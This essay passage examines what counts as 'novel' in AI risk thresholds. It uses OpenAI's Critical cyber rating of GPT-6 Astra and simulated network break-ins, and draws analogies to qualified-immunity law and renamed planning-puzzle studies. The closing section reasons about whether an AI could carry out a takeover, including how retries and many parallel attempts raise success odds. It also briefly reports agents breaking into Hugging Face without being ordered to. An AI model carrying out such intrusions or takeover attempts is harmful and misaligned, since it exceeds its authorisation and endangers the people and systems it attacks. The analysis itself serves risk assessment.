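The rating followed on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it means that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without anyone directing it along the way. This explanation paraphrases the flaws test. The table lists the main evidence, with details from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later. The last two rows of the table come from Irregular, an outside security company. GPT-5.6 Sol is the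 earlier model that OpenAI had rated High.

| Evaluation | Astra's result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, with 41 known flaws in a browser component | Full marks | Turning known flaws into attacks |
| A newer set of 20 flaws, disclosed after Astra's training data ended | Much better than GPT-5.6 Sol; also used two unknown flaws | The same, with less chance that Astra had seen the answers |
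| A widely used browser | Working attack after 29 hours, and on the official release after 12 more | Finding and using unknown flaws |
| A hardened operating system | Full control within 12 hours | Finding and using unknown flaws |
| FrontierCyber | Solved 86 of 226 tasks; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 | Attacking real software and devices |
| CyScenarioBench | Solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once | Carrying out long attacks with many stages |

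None of these results identifies a novel strategy. CyScenarioBench comes closest because a model must plan an attack and recover from its mistakes, but it can succeed with an old strategy. The decision therefore rested on the flaws test, although OpenAI did not name it as the reason. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) changed "ways to exploit" flaws to "new ways to exploit" them. The new wording sounds more like the strategy test, but any attack on a previously unknown flaw is new in the sense that nobody has attacked that flaw before.

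Attacks that use unknown flaws have well-known precedents. Stuxnet, the program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used four such flaws. Astra's ability lacks a precedent only if the description includes how many systems it can attack, how cheaply, or how little human help it needs. The net new test covers those kinds of change, so the flaws test fits "net new" better than "no ready precedent."

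OpenAI could rate Astra without settling what "novel" means, but it still had to interpret "many" and "hardened". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. One of Astra's successful attacks was on part of a browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from a flaw. OpenAI's experts watched Astra get past the sandbox of a browser's official release. The two groups may have tested different products, or "fully hardened" may be a higher standard than "hardened".

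Astra also failed all seven of the tasks that Irregular rated Elite. This is only weak evidence that it cannot solve such tasks, because a model with a 35 per cent chance of solving each task independently would fail all seven about 5 per cent of the time. Irregular's ratings are predictions of difficulty and are not always right, as Astra solved 39 per cent of the tasks rated Hard but only 30 per cent of those rated Medium.

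These disputes are easier to resolve than disputes about novelty. A tester can try more systems, and a software maker can check whether it already knew about a flaw. But nobody can check whether a strategy is novel until someone decides how much of its detail to count.

### A network with no planted way in

Evidence closer to the strategy test came in December, when the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the Institute's hardest simulated company network so far. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The design had also gone through a security review, according to the Institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and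 GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the models because the Institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start.

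The AI Security Institute credited both models with original security research and judged that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating. Unlike a test with a planted route, Zero Energy required a model to find a route that the designers did not know was there. The route was "original" in a definite and useful sense, because it was new to the designers.

It is less clear whether this was a novel strategy, because a route that the designers missed can still consist of standard techniques. A route through one particular network is almost always new when described in full, as at MITRE's lowest level of description. But defenders don't need to settle this. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. That is reasonable advice even if every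 technique was old, because a model could combine them more cheaply and reliably than before.

### When officials benefit from novelty

In American law, a lack of precedent can protect the person who caused the harm. People can sue officials for damages for violating their constitutional rights. But since *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), officials have had qualified immunity unless they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known about. One reason is that officers should have fair warning, and so should not have to pay damages for breaking a rule that no court had made clear.

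An official therefore benefits from a detailed description of the case, because fewer precedents match it. A company trying to avoid a Critical rating would benefit from a vague description, because almost any threat resembles an earlier one when described vaguely. Uncertainty about the law also preserves an official's immunity, whereas OpenAI took precautions because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

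The Supreme Court has repeatedly warned judges against describing rights too generally. In *Anderson v. Creighton* (1987), an FBI agent had searched a family's home without a warrant for a bank robbery suspect who was not there. An appeals court denied the agent immunity because the law clearly forbade warrantless home searches without probable cause and an emergency. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, thought this described the right much too broadly. The right to due process is clearly established, so on that approach any violation of due process, however debatable, would violate a clearly established right. Scalia required the unlawfulness to be apparent from earlier law, but he did not require an earlier case about the very same action.

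Scalia repeated the warning in *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011). The government had arrested Abdullah al-Kidd, an American citizen, as a witness for a trial but never called him to testify. He sued the former attorney general, John Ashcroft, for using such arrests as a pretext to detain terrorism suspects. Scalia wrote that the general ban on unreasonable seizures was of little help in deciding whether this particular practice was clearly unlawful. Earlier cases did not have to be directly on point, but they had to put the question "beyond debate".

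Two prison cases limit how similar an earlier case must be. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), Alabama guards had handcuffed Larry Hope to a hitching post for seven hours, shirtless in the sun, with water only once or twice. The appeal court found this unconstitutional but granted the guards immunity because no earlier case had materially similar facts. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that officials can have fair warning that their conduct is unlawful "even in novel factual circumstances." It relied partly on a 1974 ruling against handcuffing prisoners to fences and cells for long periods.

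In *Taylor v. Riojas* (2020), Trent Taylor, a Texas prisoner, said that officers had kept him for six days in two filthy cells, one covered in excrement and the other with sewage on the floor where he slept. The appeals court granted immunity because its precedents on such cells involved stays of months rather than days. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that no reasonable officer could have thought these conditions lawful. Taylor's stay was shorter than those in the earlier cases, but that difference could not have led a reasonable officer to think the treatment was acceptable.

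*Baxter v. Bracey* had the opposite outcome. Alexander Baxter, a burglary suspect in Nashville, said he was sitting on a basement floor with his hands raised when an officer released a police dog, which bit him. In 2012 the appeal court that later heard his case had denied immunity to an officer whose dog attacked a man lying on the ground. But in 2018 it granted immunity in Baxter's case because he had cited no case showing that raised hands alone made the use of a dog unlawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2020, a few months before it ruled for Taylor.

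Critics often summarise the decision as a distinction between sitting and lying down, which is fair but leaves out other differences between the cases. Baxter had run from the police and hidden in an unfamiliar building, while the 2012 case involved a poorly trained dog, no warning and people who were not fleeing. These differences are far more relevant than posture to how dangerous a suspect might be. But they matter much less once the suspect is sitting still with his hands in view, as Baxter said he was.

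### The most specific tradition

Scalia proposed a general rule for choosing the level of description in *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989). Carole D. was married to Gerald D. when she had an affair with Michael H. and gave birth to a daughter. Blood tests showed a more than 98 per cent chance that Michael was the father, but California law treated the husband as the father. Michael, who had lived with the girl for several months, argued that the Constitution protected his relationship with her.

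American courts sometimes decide whether the Constitution protects an unwritten right by asking whether tradition protects it. In a case about the natural father of a child born to another man's wife, Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought the relevant tradition was the protection of parenthood. Justice Antonin Scalia wanted to use the most specific tradition that either protected or denied the claimed right. He found one about natural fathers in that position, which gave them no protection. Without one that specific, he would have consulted the tradition about natural fathers in general. He argued that broad traditions are so imprecise that judges can use them to impose their own views.

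Only one other justice, William Rehnquist, joined the footnote containing this rule. Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result but refused to commit the Court to the most specific level. O'Connor pointed to earlier cases that had used broader levels, including *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the Court struck down a ban on interracial marriage even though Virginia's most specific tradition was to punish such marriages. Scalia could reply that the Constitution's separate guarantee of equal protection was enough to decide *Loving*, but the Court would still have to decide which people the law must treat as equals.

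The legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Michael Dorf raised a deeper objection in *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights* (1990), arguing that specificity has no single scale. Scalia's description included the adultery but not the length of the affair or Michael's part in the girl's early life. With those facts added, there might be no tradition at all, and a judge would have to choose which fact to remove. Removing the adultery leaves the class of natural fathers, whom the law often protected, while removing the fatherhood leaves adulterers, whom it did not. As with Venn's consumptive Englishman, the broader classes support opposite conclusions, and the instruction to be specific does not help a judge choose between them.

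A judge who follows Scalia's rule cannot ignore a clear and closely matching tradition merely because a broader one is more attractive. But a specific tradition can be unjust, so the rule's value depends on which practices it preserves.

### Demanding the closest match

The immunity cases and Scalia's footnote suggest the same solution, which is to find the earlier case that matches most closely and follow it. This resembles Reichenbach's narrowest-class rule, but without the requirement of reliable statistics. Courts don't need them because one decision by a higher court is binding, however few similar cases there are.

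Even the closest precedent may not be close enough. Baxter's lawyers had an earlier case from the same court about a police dog and a suspect who had surrendered, but it did not help him. The judges needed a standard for deciding which differences matter. A sensible one is whether a difference affects the reason for the earlier decision. If releasing the dog was wrong because the man had surrendered and was no danger, it matters little whether he was sitting or lying down. Judges would have to agree on the reason for the earlier decision, but that is more useful to argue about than the suspect's posture.

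The most outrageous conduct may have no close precedent because hardly anyone attempts it. Judge Richard Posner observed in 1990 that no one had ever sued welfare officials for selling foster children into slavery. He said that officials sued for this would not be immune, although a strict requirement for similar cases would make them so.

The immunity rule can also keep the missing precedent from being set. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), judges have been free to grant immunity without deciding whether the official broke the law. In 2019 a federal appeal court granted immunity this way to police officers in Fresno, California, who had allegedly stolen about $225,000 while carrying out a search warrant. The court held that no earlier case clearly established that stealing property covered by a warrant was an unreasonable seizure, but it did not decide whether such theft was one. The next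 officer accused of the same thing could therefore also argue that no precedent clearly prohibited it.

For AI models, the closest match would usually be the previous model. For Astra, that was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. An assessor who followed that precedent would have rated Astra High too, and could have given each later model the same rating as long as it differed only slightly from the one before.

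### Fixing a baseline and something to measure

The alternative is to drop the word "novel" and state in advance what a model or an official must do to trigger the rule. For example, a company could replace the strategy test with a rule that applies if the model breaks into at least 10 of 20 fully updated systems chosen by an outside tester, without human help and for less than $1,000, while a security team tries to stop it. People could argue before the test about whether 10 is the right number, but they would have little to dispute about the result.

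The guards in *Hope v. Pelzer* worked under Alabama prison rules that required them to log offers of water and toilet breaks, made every 15 minutes, for each man on the hitching post. They could follow this rule without researching whether any court had considered a hitching post. There was no such log for Hope's seven hours on the post, and the Supreme Court treated the guards' neglect of the rules as one sign that they knew their conduct was wrong.

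The Preparedness Framework comes closest to this approach in its threshold for AI self-improvement. A model can reach the Critical level by causing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. Applying this test doesn't require judging whether such progress has a precedent. But at that pace, about three generations of models would appear in three months, before anyone could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a research agent better than any human scientist, which is harder to define.

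Measurements also become less useful over time. OpenAI retired two of its older cybersecurity evaluations because models had become too good for the scores to show any difference. Astra's full marks on ExploitBench are suspect because, in one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it had memorized in training. A fixed baseline becomes harder to use as software and people's habits change, because measuring how much a model adds to 2021's tools requires a comparison group that uses only those tools.

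Measurable conditions have a more basic limitation, which is that people can write them only for dangers they have thought of. In 2000, the FAA could have set precise limits on weapons and explosives and still had no rule about hijackers who wanted to crash the plane. Words like "novel" and "clearly established" are vague partly so that they can cover what nobody foresaw. The Supreme Court did not need a Texas rule specifying how many days a prisoner may be made to sleep in sewage to rule in Taylor's favour.

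This is a good reason to keep a vague condition alongside a measurable one, as OpenAI's two tests for Critical do. When the measurable test is met, as it was for Astra, nobody has to decide what counts as novel. Otherwise someone still has to judge, and it matters who. Judges, who do not work for the police, decide whether a police officer had fair warning. At OpenAI, an internal group of the company's leaders recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and senior management can reject the recommendation, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. OpenAI therefore both chooses how to describe a new danger and bears the burden if it calls that danger unprecedented.

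## Renamed planning puzzles: what counts as new for a language model

Courts and companies decide whether something is novel by interpreting a rule's wording, but for language models, researchers can partly settle the question by experiment. They change one feature of a task that a model can do and see whether the model still succeeds. The best-known experiments of this kind use toy blocks.

### One puzzle in two vocabularies

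Blocksworld is an old test problem for planning programs. A hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time, and cannot move a block that has another on top. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gave language models the rules, a solved example and a new problem in plain English. In one problem, a yellow block sits on an orange one and a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to get the orange block onto the red one. This takes only four moves: take the yellow block off, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one. GPT-4 used six because it first moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. Its answer still counted as correct, since any plan that works is valid.

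Words such as "stack" might help a model recall similar puzzles from its training instead of working from the rules. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore disguised the puzzles by replacing the names with misleading words or random strings. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The rules still state when a player may attack something and what happens next, so a planning program that ignores what words mean would treat the original and the disguised version as identical. A disguised puzzle has precedents for its structure but not its wording.

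Early models' success depended heavily on the wording. GPT-4 solved 34.3 per cent of 600 plain problems and 4.3 per cent of the disguised ones. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the best conventional model on plain problems, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent of them but only five of the 600 disguised ones. A dictionary that translated the disguised words back raised GPT-4's score only to 10 per cent, so not knowing what the words stood for was only part of its difficulty.

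OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems, 52.8 per cent of those with misleading words and 37.3 per cent of those with random strings. It also did poorly on longer problems in the familiar wording, solving 23.6 per cent of 110 that needed at least 20 moves. An ordinary planning program solved all 600 of the original problems, in any vocabulary, in about a quarter of a second each.

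### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models depend much less on the names. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems of eight types, including puzzles about lifts and delivery lorries. Some of their Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in the original test. They then replaced every name with a random string and used a program to check each plan.

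| Solver | Solved with plain names | Solved with random strings | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 | 100% |

GPT-5 solved more problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro when they had their original names, but the number it solved fell by a larger proportion when the names changed. A good score on familiar problems therefore doesn't show how well a model handles unfamiliar ones.

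In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight renamed puzzle types, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, and could then have drawn on training text about them. It never identified the other four. Renaming led it to solve seven fewer problems in each group, down from 104 to 97 on the types it identified and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition explained its success, the number should have fallen more on the types it didn't identify.

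Models released within a few months of each other can still differ widely. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5.4 without outside tools solved 33.3 per cent of disguised Blocksworld problems, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 per cent. On a delivery puzzle, GPT-5.4's score fell from 49.3 to 7.3 per cent when the names were misleading, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97 per cent with either set of names. These figures are rougher than Corrêa's because each run had only 50 problems and another language model graded the answers.

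"New wording" can mean anything from a few replaced names to all of them. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a larger share of the names each time. It solved 27 with no names replaced, 25 with a quarter replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three-quarters and 16 with all. The small differences mean little with so few problems, but the overall decline suggests that there was no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar wording.

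The choice of replacement words matters too. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave another model, QwQ-32B, 300 puzzles using 15 sets of replacement words. Its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 per cent, compared with 96 per cent in plain words. It did worst when the new words formed a sensible story, such as planting and harvesting, and better when the words were unrelated. The difficulty therefore came partly from familiar words whose usual meanings didn't fit the puzzle.

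### When a working method stops working

A task can also look familiar but have a new structure, which is the reverse of a disguised puzzle. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (September 2026), Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues tested agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They took tasks that GPT-5.5 had completed, found an unstated assumption behind each solution, and made it false. For example, if an agent saved its work in a certain folder, the altered version might make that folder read-only. The instructions and the test for success stay the same, so anyone who reads only the instructions would see an exact precedent for the altered task.

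Average success across seven models fell from 84.1 per cent on the original tasks to 53.4 per cent on the altered ones in one set, from 63.6 to 37.6 in a second, and from 56.2 to 39.8 in a third. Scores on the original tasks were again a poor guide to scores on the altered ones. In the first set, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5 per cent to 92.7) but lower on the altered ones (61.9 to 74.7).

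Telling the agents in advance what had changed recovered, on average, about 72 per cent of the success they had lost on the first set, so most of the difficulty was in working out what had gone wrong, not just in noticing that something had. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80 per cent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5 per cent and Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1 per cent. Weaker agents more often repeated the command that had just failed.

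The drop does not show how often a random change would make an agent fail. Singh and colleagues kept an altered task only if the original solution failed on it, which excluded changes that made no difference. They also required GPT-5.5 to have solved the altered task at least once, which probably inflates GPT-5.5's score. And an altered task usually involves more work, so some of the drop might have occurred even if the agents had seen such changes many times before.

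### Matching the description to what the system has learned

These experiments suggest that, to predict what a system can do, a forecaster should describe tasks at the level at which the system generalises. The forecaster can find that level by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the system's success rate changes. The description can leave out names if changing them makes no difference, but it has to include whether a folder is read-only if that affects the success rate.

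The rule is close to Salmon's requirement that no relevant factor should divide a class. Someone testing a model can generate another thousand puzzles to check whether a factor matters, whereas Judge Weinstein could not generate new cases to find out whether beginner couriers at Kennedy Airport carry less. Under this rule, novelty also depends on the system being tested. A Blocksworld problem with random names was new to GPT-4.1 in every way that affected its success, but hardly new to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

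Philosophers have argued about a very similar question for decades. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine that Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one nearby. The process that produced her belief belongs to several types: seeing, which is fairly reliable; judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, which may be more reliable; and, because she is looking through glass, identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally very unreliable. The theory can't be used to decide whether Smith's belief is justified until someone chooses a type, and philosophers call the problem of making this choice the generality problem.

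Conee and Feldman required a solution to follow a principle, so that nobody could pick whichever type gave the answer they already wanted. They compared unprincipled solutions to saying that a horse won a race because it was "the suitable type" of horse. They also required a solution to give plausible verdicts, and to base them on the reliability of the process rather than on some other standard under that name. After reviewing the proposals of the time, they called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

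In 2004, James Beebe proposed an answer based on the algorithm the mind runs. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, explain that he grouped two pieces of thinking together only if they solve the same kind of problem, by the same step-by-step procedure, in minds with the same basic capacities. Within that group, he took the broadest class that no further factor divides into parts with different rates of true belief. Smith's class might specify good light and a short distance, but not the day of the week.

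Dutant and Olsson proved that no class containing both successes and mistakes can pass Beebe's test. Suppose a procedure gives true beliefs 80 per cent of the time. Its results can be divided into the true ones and the false ones, which have rates of 100 and 0 per cent. Because this division changes the rate, the original class fails. A lucky guess then counts as perfectly reliable. Salmon had avoided this problem by forbidding divisions that mention the outcome, but Beebe left that condition out.

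The theory still fails with the condition restored. Suppose Smith calls any tree with large leaves a maple. Her method is poor, but she will usually be right if she happens to live among maples, and the description "near maples" does not mention the outcome. Under Beebe's answer, her belief would therefore count as reliably formed. Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, argues that a later repair also fails.

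The maple objection is serious for a theory of justification but much less serious for a forecaster. Someone who wants to know whether Smith will be right this time should take the surrounding maples into account. Likewise, someone predicting whether an AI agent will succeed should use every helpful circumstance known beforehand, whether or not the agent deserves credit for it.

People often say that learned systems succeed only on tasks similar to their training. Forecasters, too, can make this claim impossible to disprove if they judge similarity by whether the system succeeded. They have to specify the kind of similarity before the test, as Corrêa and colleagues did by replacing the names in planning puzzles and keeping the structure.

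Beebe's emphasis on the algorithm is still useful because the algorithm determines which cases are new. Lyons notes in *Algorithm and Parameters* that a machine can multiply by looking up the answer in a table, by repeated addition, or by the method children learn at school. If the table stops at 12 × 12, a machine that relies on it cannot compute 17 × 23, but machines using the other two methods can do so routinely, even if all three had perfect records until then. Lyons classifies a mental process by its algorithm and the conditions that affect how it runs, such as attention or drunkenness. For a language model, one such condition is how much it reasons before acting. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning level from low to high increased its success rate on the first set of altered computer tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent.

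Researchers can also find evidence about a model's algorithm in its internal activity. Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded this activity in QwQ-32B as it solved disguised puzzles. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, the model's representation of "attack", which stood for "pick up" in one disguise, grew more like its representations of the words that stood for "pick up" in other disguises. When the researchers inserted these later representations early in the model's reasoning on new puzzles, accuracy rose, in the best case from 33 to 43 per cent. The model was therefore relying partly on what an action does, not only on its name.

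The same model used a different method when the names were random strings. It recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated the names back and finished after about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. By Beebe's standard, two renamed versions of one puzzle can belong to different classes, and a good score on one is weak evidence of how the model will do on the other.

### A level that moves

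A system can generalise at different levels on different tasks. When random names replaced the original ones, GPT-5 solved 84 per cent as many problems as before in a puzzle about tightening nuts, but only 30 per cent as many in one about painting floor tiles. The first result would not have predicted the second, so a forecaster who wants to know how a model would cope with an unfamiliar computer network needs tests on networks.

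The level also shifts with each new model, and developers can shift it deliberately through training. After Singh and colleagues trained a small model on ordinary computer tasks, it solved 11.1 per cent of the altered tasks. When half of the training tasks were altered, it solved between 27.6 and 29.5 per cent of the altered tasks and did no worse on the originals. An experiment can therefore go out of date within months. The claim that language models cannot plan once the names change was well supported in early 2024 but was false of the best models two years later.

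This is a reason to repeat the tests while keeping the rule. A harder problem is that testing one change at a time can miss changes that cause failure only in combination. An agent may cope with a read-only folder or a missing program alone, yet fail when it needs the missing program to unlock the folder. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover several changes at once or very long tasks, and a takeover would involve both.

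### Familiar parts in new combinations

Daniel Keysers and colleagues at Google proposed a way to measure this kind of novelty in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020). They compared a model's training examples with its test questions twice, once by the parts they contain and once by how those parts fit together. If *p* is an item's share of the training data and *q* its share of the test, the difference between the two sets is

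1 − Σ *p*^α *q*^(1−α),

where the sum covers every item. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for parts. For combinations they used 0.1, which makes it matter much more whether a combination occurred in training at all than how often it did.

Suppose a robot trains on two commands in equal numbers, "open the door" and "close the window". The test uses those two plus "open the window" and "close the door", again in equal numbers. The parts are "open", "close", "door" and "window", and each makes up a quarter of both sets, so the difference in parts is 0. Only two of the four tested combinations occurred in training. The sum for combinations is 2 × 0.5^0.1 × 0.25^0.9, or about 0.54, so the difference in combinations is 0.46. If the test used only the two new commands, that difference would be 1.

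Keysers and colleagues trained three types of neural network to turn questions, mostly about films, into database searches. The networks got more than 95 per cent right when the test questions were a random sample. Accuracy fell below 20 per cent when the researchers kept the parts almost the same in the training and test questions but made the combinations as different as they could. Those networks were small and learned only from these questions, so the results are weak evidence about today's models. The method is still useful because it replaces the label "new combination" with a measure of how different the combinations are, which anyone can calculate before the test.

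Judging a plan's novelty by how it combines its parts still requires someone to choose the level at which to divide it. If "open the door" counts as a single part, the robot's test contains new parts, not just new combinations. For the plan in which an AI system forges government orders, the parts might be renting computers, deceiving an official and imitating a document, but an analyst could divide each of these into dozens of smaller actions. Counting how often the parts occur together in a modern model's training data would also be a huge task, and few people outside the company that trained the model could attempt it.

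Even if every step is familiar, a long plan gives a system many chances to fail. Suppose a plan has 32 steps, a system succeeds at each one 95 per cent of the time, and a single failure ruins the plan. The system's chance of completing it is 0.95³², or 19 per cent. To have an even chance of finishing, the system would need to succeed 97.9 per cent of the time at each step.

The simulated break-in that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete also has 32 steps, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If all steps were equally hard and independent, finishing three times in ten would imply a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step, though with only ten attempts, any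 rate between about 92 and 99 per cent would fit. At 96.3 per cent, the model should have completed about 18 steps on average, not 22. The difference may be due to chance, or the later steps may be harder.

The simple calculation is most misleading when a system can notice a failure and try again. With one more try at each step, a success rate of 95 per cent becomes 99.75 per cent, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 19 to 92 per cent. AISI's simulation made retrying easy, because nobody was defending the network and setting off an alert carried no penalty. In a real break-in, the first failure might alert a defender, who could make the second try harder. By December, later models were getting into a harder simulated network in every completed run, but that network had no defenders either.

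### Can a learned system carry out an unprecedented takeover?

These results bear on the argument that AI cannot carry out a takeover because a takeover has no precedent to learn from. The argument holds only if learned systems fail at tasks without precedents, not merely if they succeed at tasks with them. For each of four levels of description, the table shows whether it is true both that a takeover is new and that learned systems fail at new tasks.

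| Level of description | Is a takeover by AI new? | Do learned systems fail at what is new at this level? |
|---|---|---|
| General aim, such as gathering resources and avoiding detection | No | Hard to test, since almost every task has a precedent |
| Known steps in a new combination | Probably | Sometimes, but the best models often succeed |
| A long plan, never practised, against people who fight back | Yes, if reading about coups does not count as practice | Nobody has tested this properly |
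| Exact names, places and actions | Yes | No |

The argument fails at the most general level of description because a takeover has many precedents. It also fails at the most detailed level because models do unprecedented things every day. Each of the 231 disguised problems Gemini 3.1 Pro solved was new in its details, as is almost any letter or computer program a model writes.

The second level is more promising for the argument, since the altered computer tasks show that unfamiliar conditions lower success rates. But GPT-5.5 still completed about three-quarters of those tasks, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face combined familiar techniques in an attack that nobody had ordered. A lower success rate supports the weaker conclusion that an attempted takeover would probably fail. That is less reassuring if many copies of a system can try, since 100 independent attempts with a 1 per cent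 chance each would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, however, because an early failure would put everyone else on guard.

Learned systems can work out how events will unfold in at least some cases, so the general claim that they cannot, which Yann LeCun and others have defended, is too strong. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, a model had to write its whole plan without being able to try a move and see what happened. Several correct plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5, for a puzzle about lifts, had 1,729. To have a 50 per cent chance of writing a plan that long without a mistake, a system would have to get each step right 99.96 per cent of the time. Many of those steps were probably repetitive, but the model still had to keep track of what each one changed.

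LeCun's side can fairly reply that these puzzles come with a complete list of rules, while no such list exists for how a suspicious official will react to a strange order. This reply moves the argument to the third level of the table, where their case is strongest. A system at that level would face people who respond to what it does, and it could not practise or undo its mistakes.

Even at that level, the system might not have to foresee everything. Human plotters don't, and Cortés changed his plans repeatedly. A system that can act, observe the result and adjust needs to predict only a little way ahead. The altered computer tasks measure that ability on a small scale, and the best agents usually did adjust. But those agents could repeat a failed command without consequences, whereas a plotter who sends an unconvincing order may not get to send another.

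The third level could therefore make both claims true, but the available evidence doesn't establish it. The most useful tests would vary its conditions one at a time, for example by running the same simulated break-in with and without defenders, then with and without a second try. AISI has said it will build simulations with active monitoring and real-time response. If success fell to nearly zero whenever defenders fought back, and stayed there as models improved, the argument would have real support, at least for break-ins. If success fell only from 90 to 60 per cent, the lack of a precedent would be a poor reason to feel safe.
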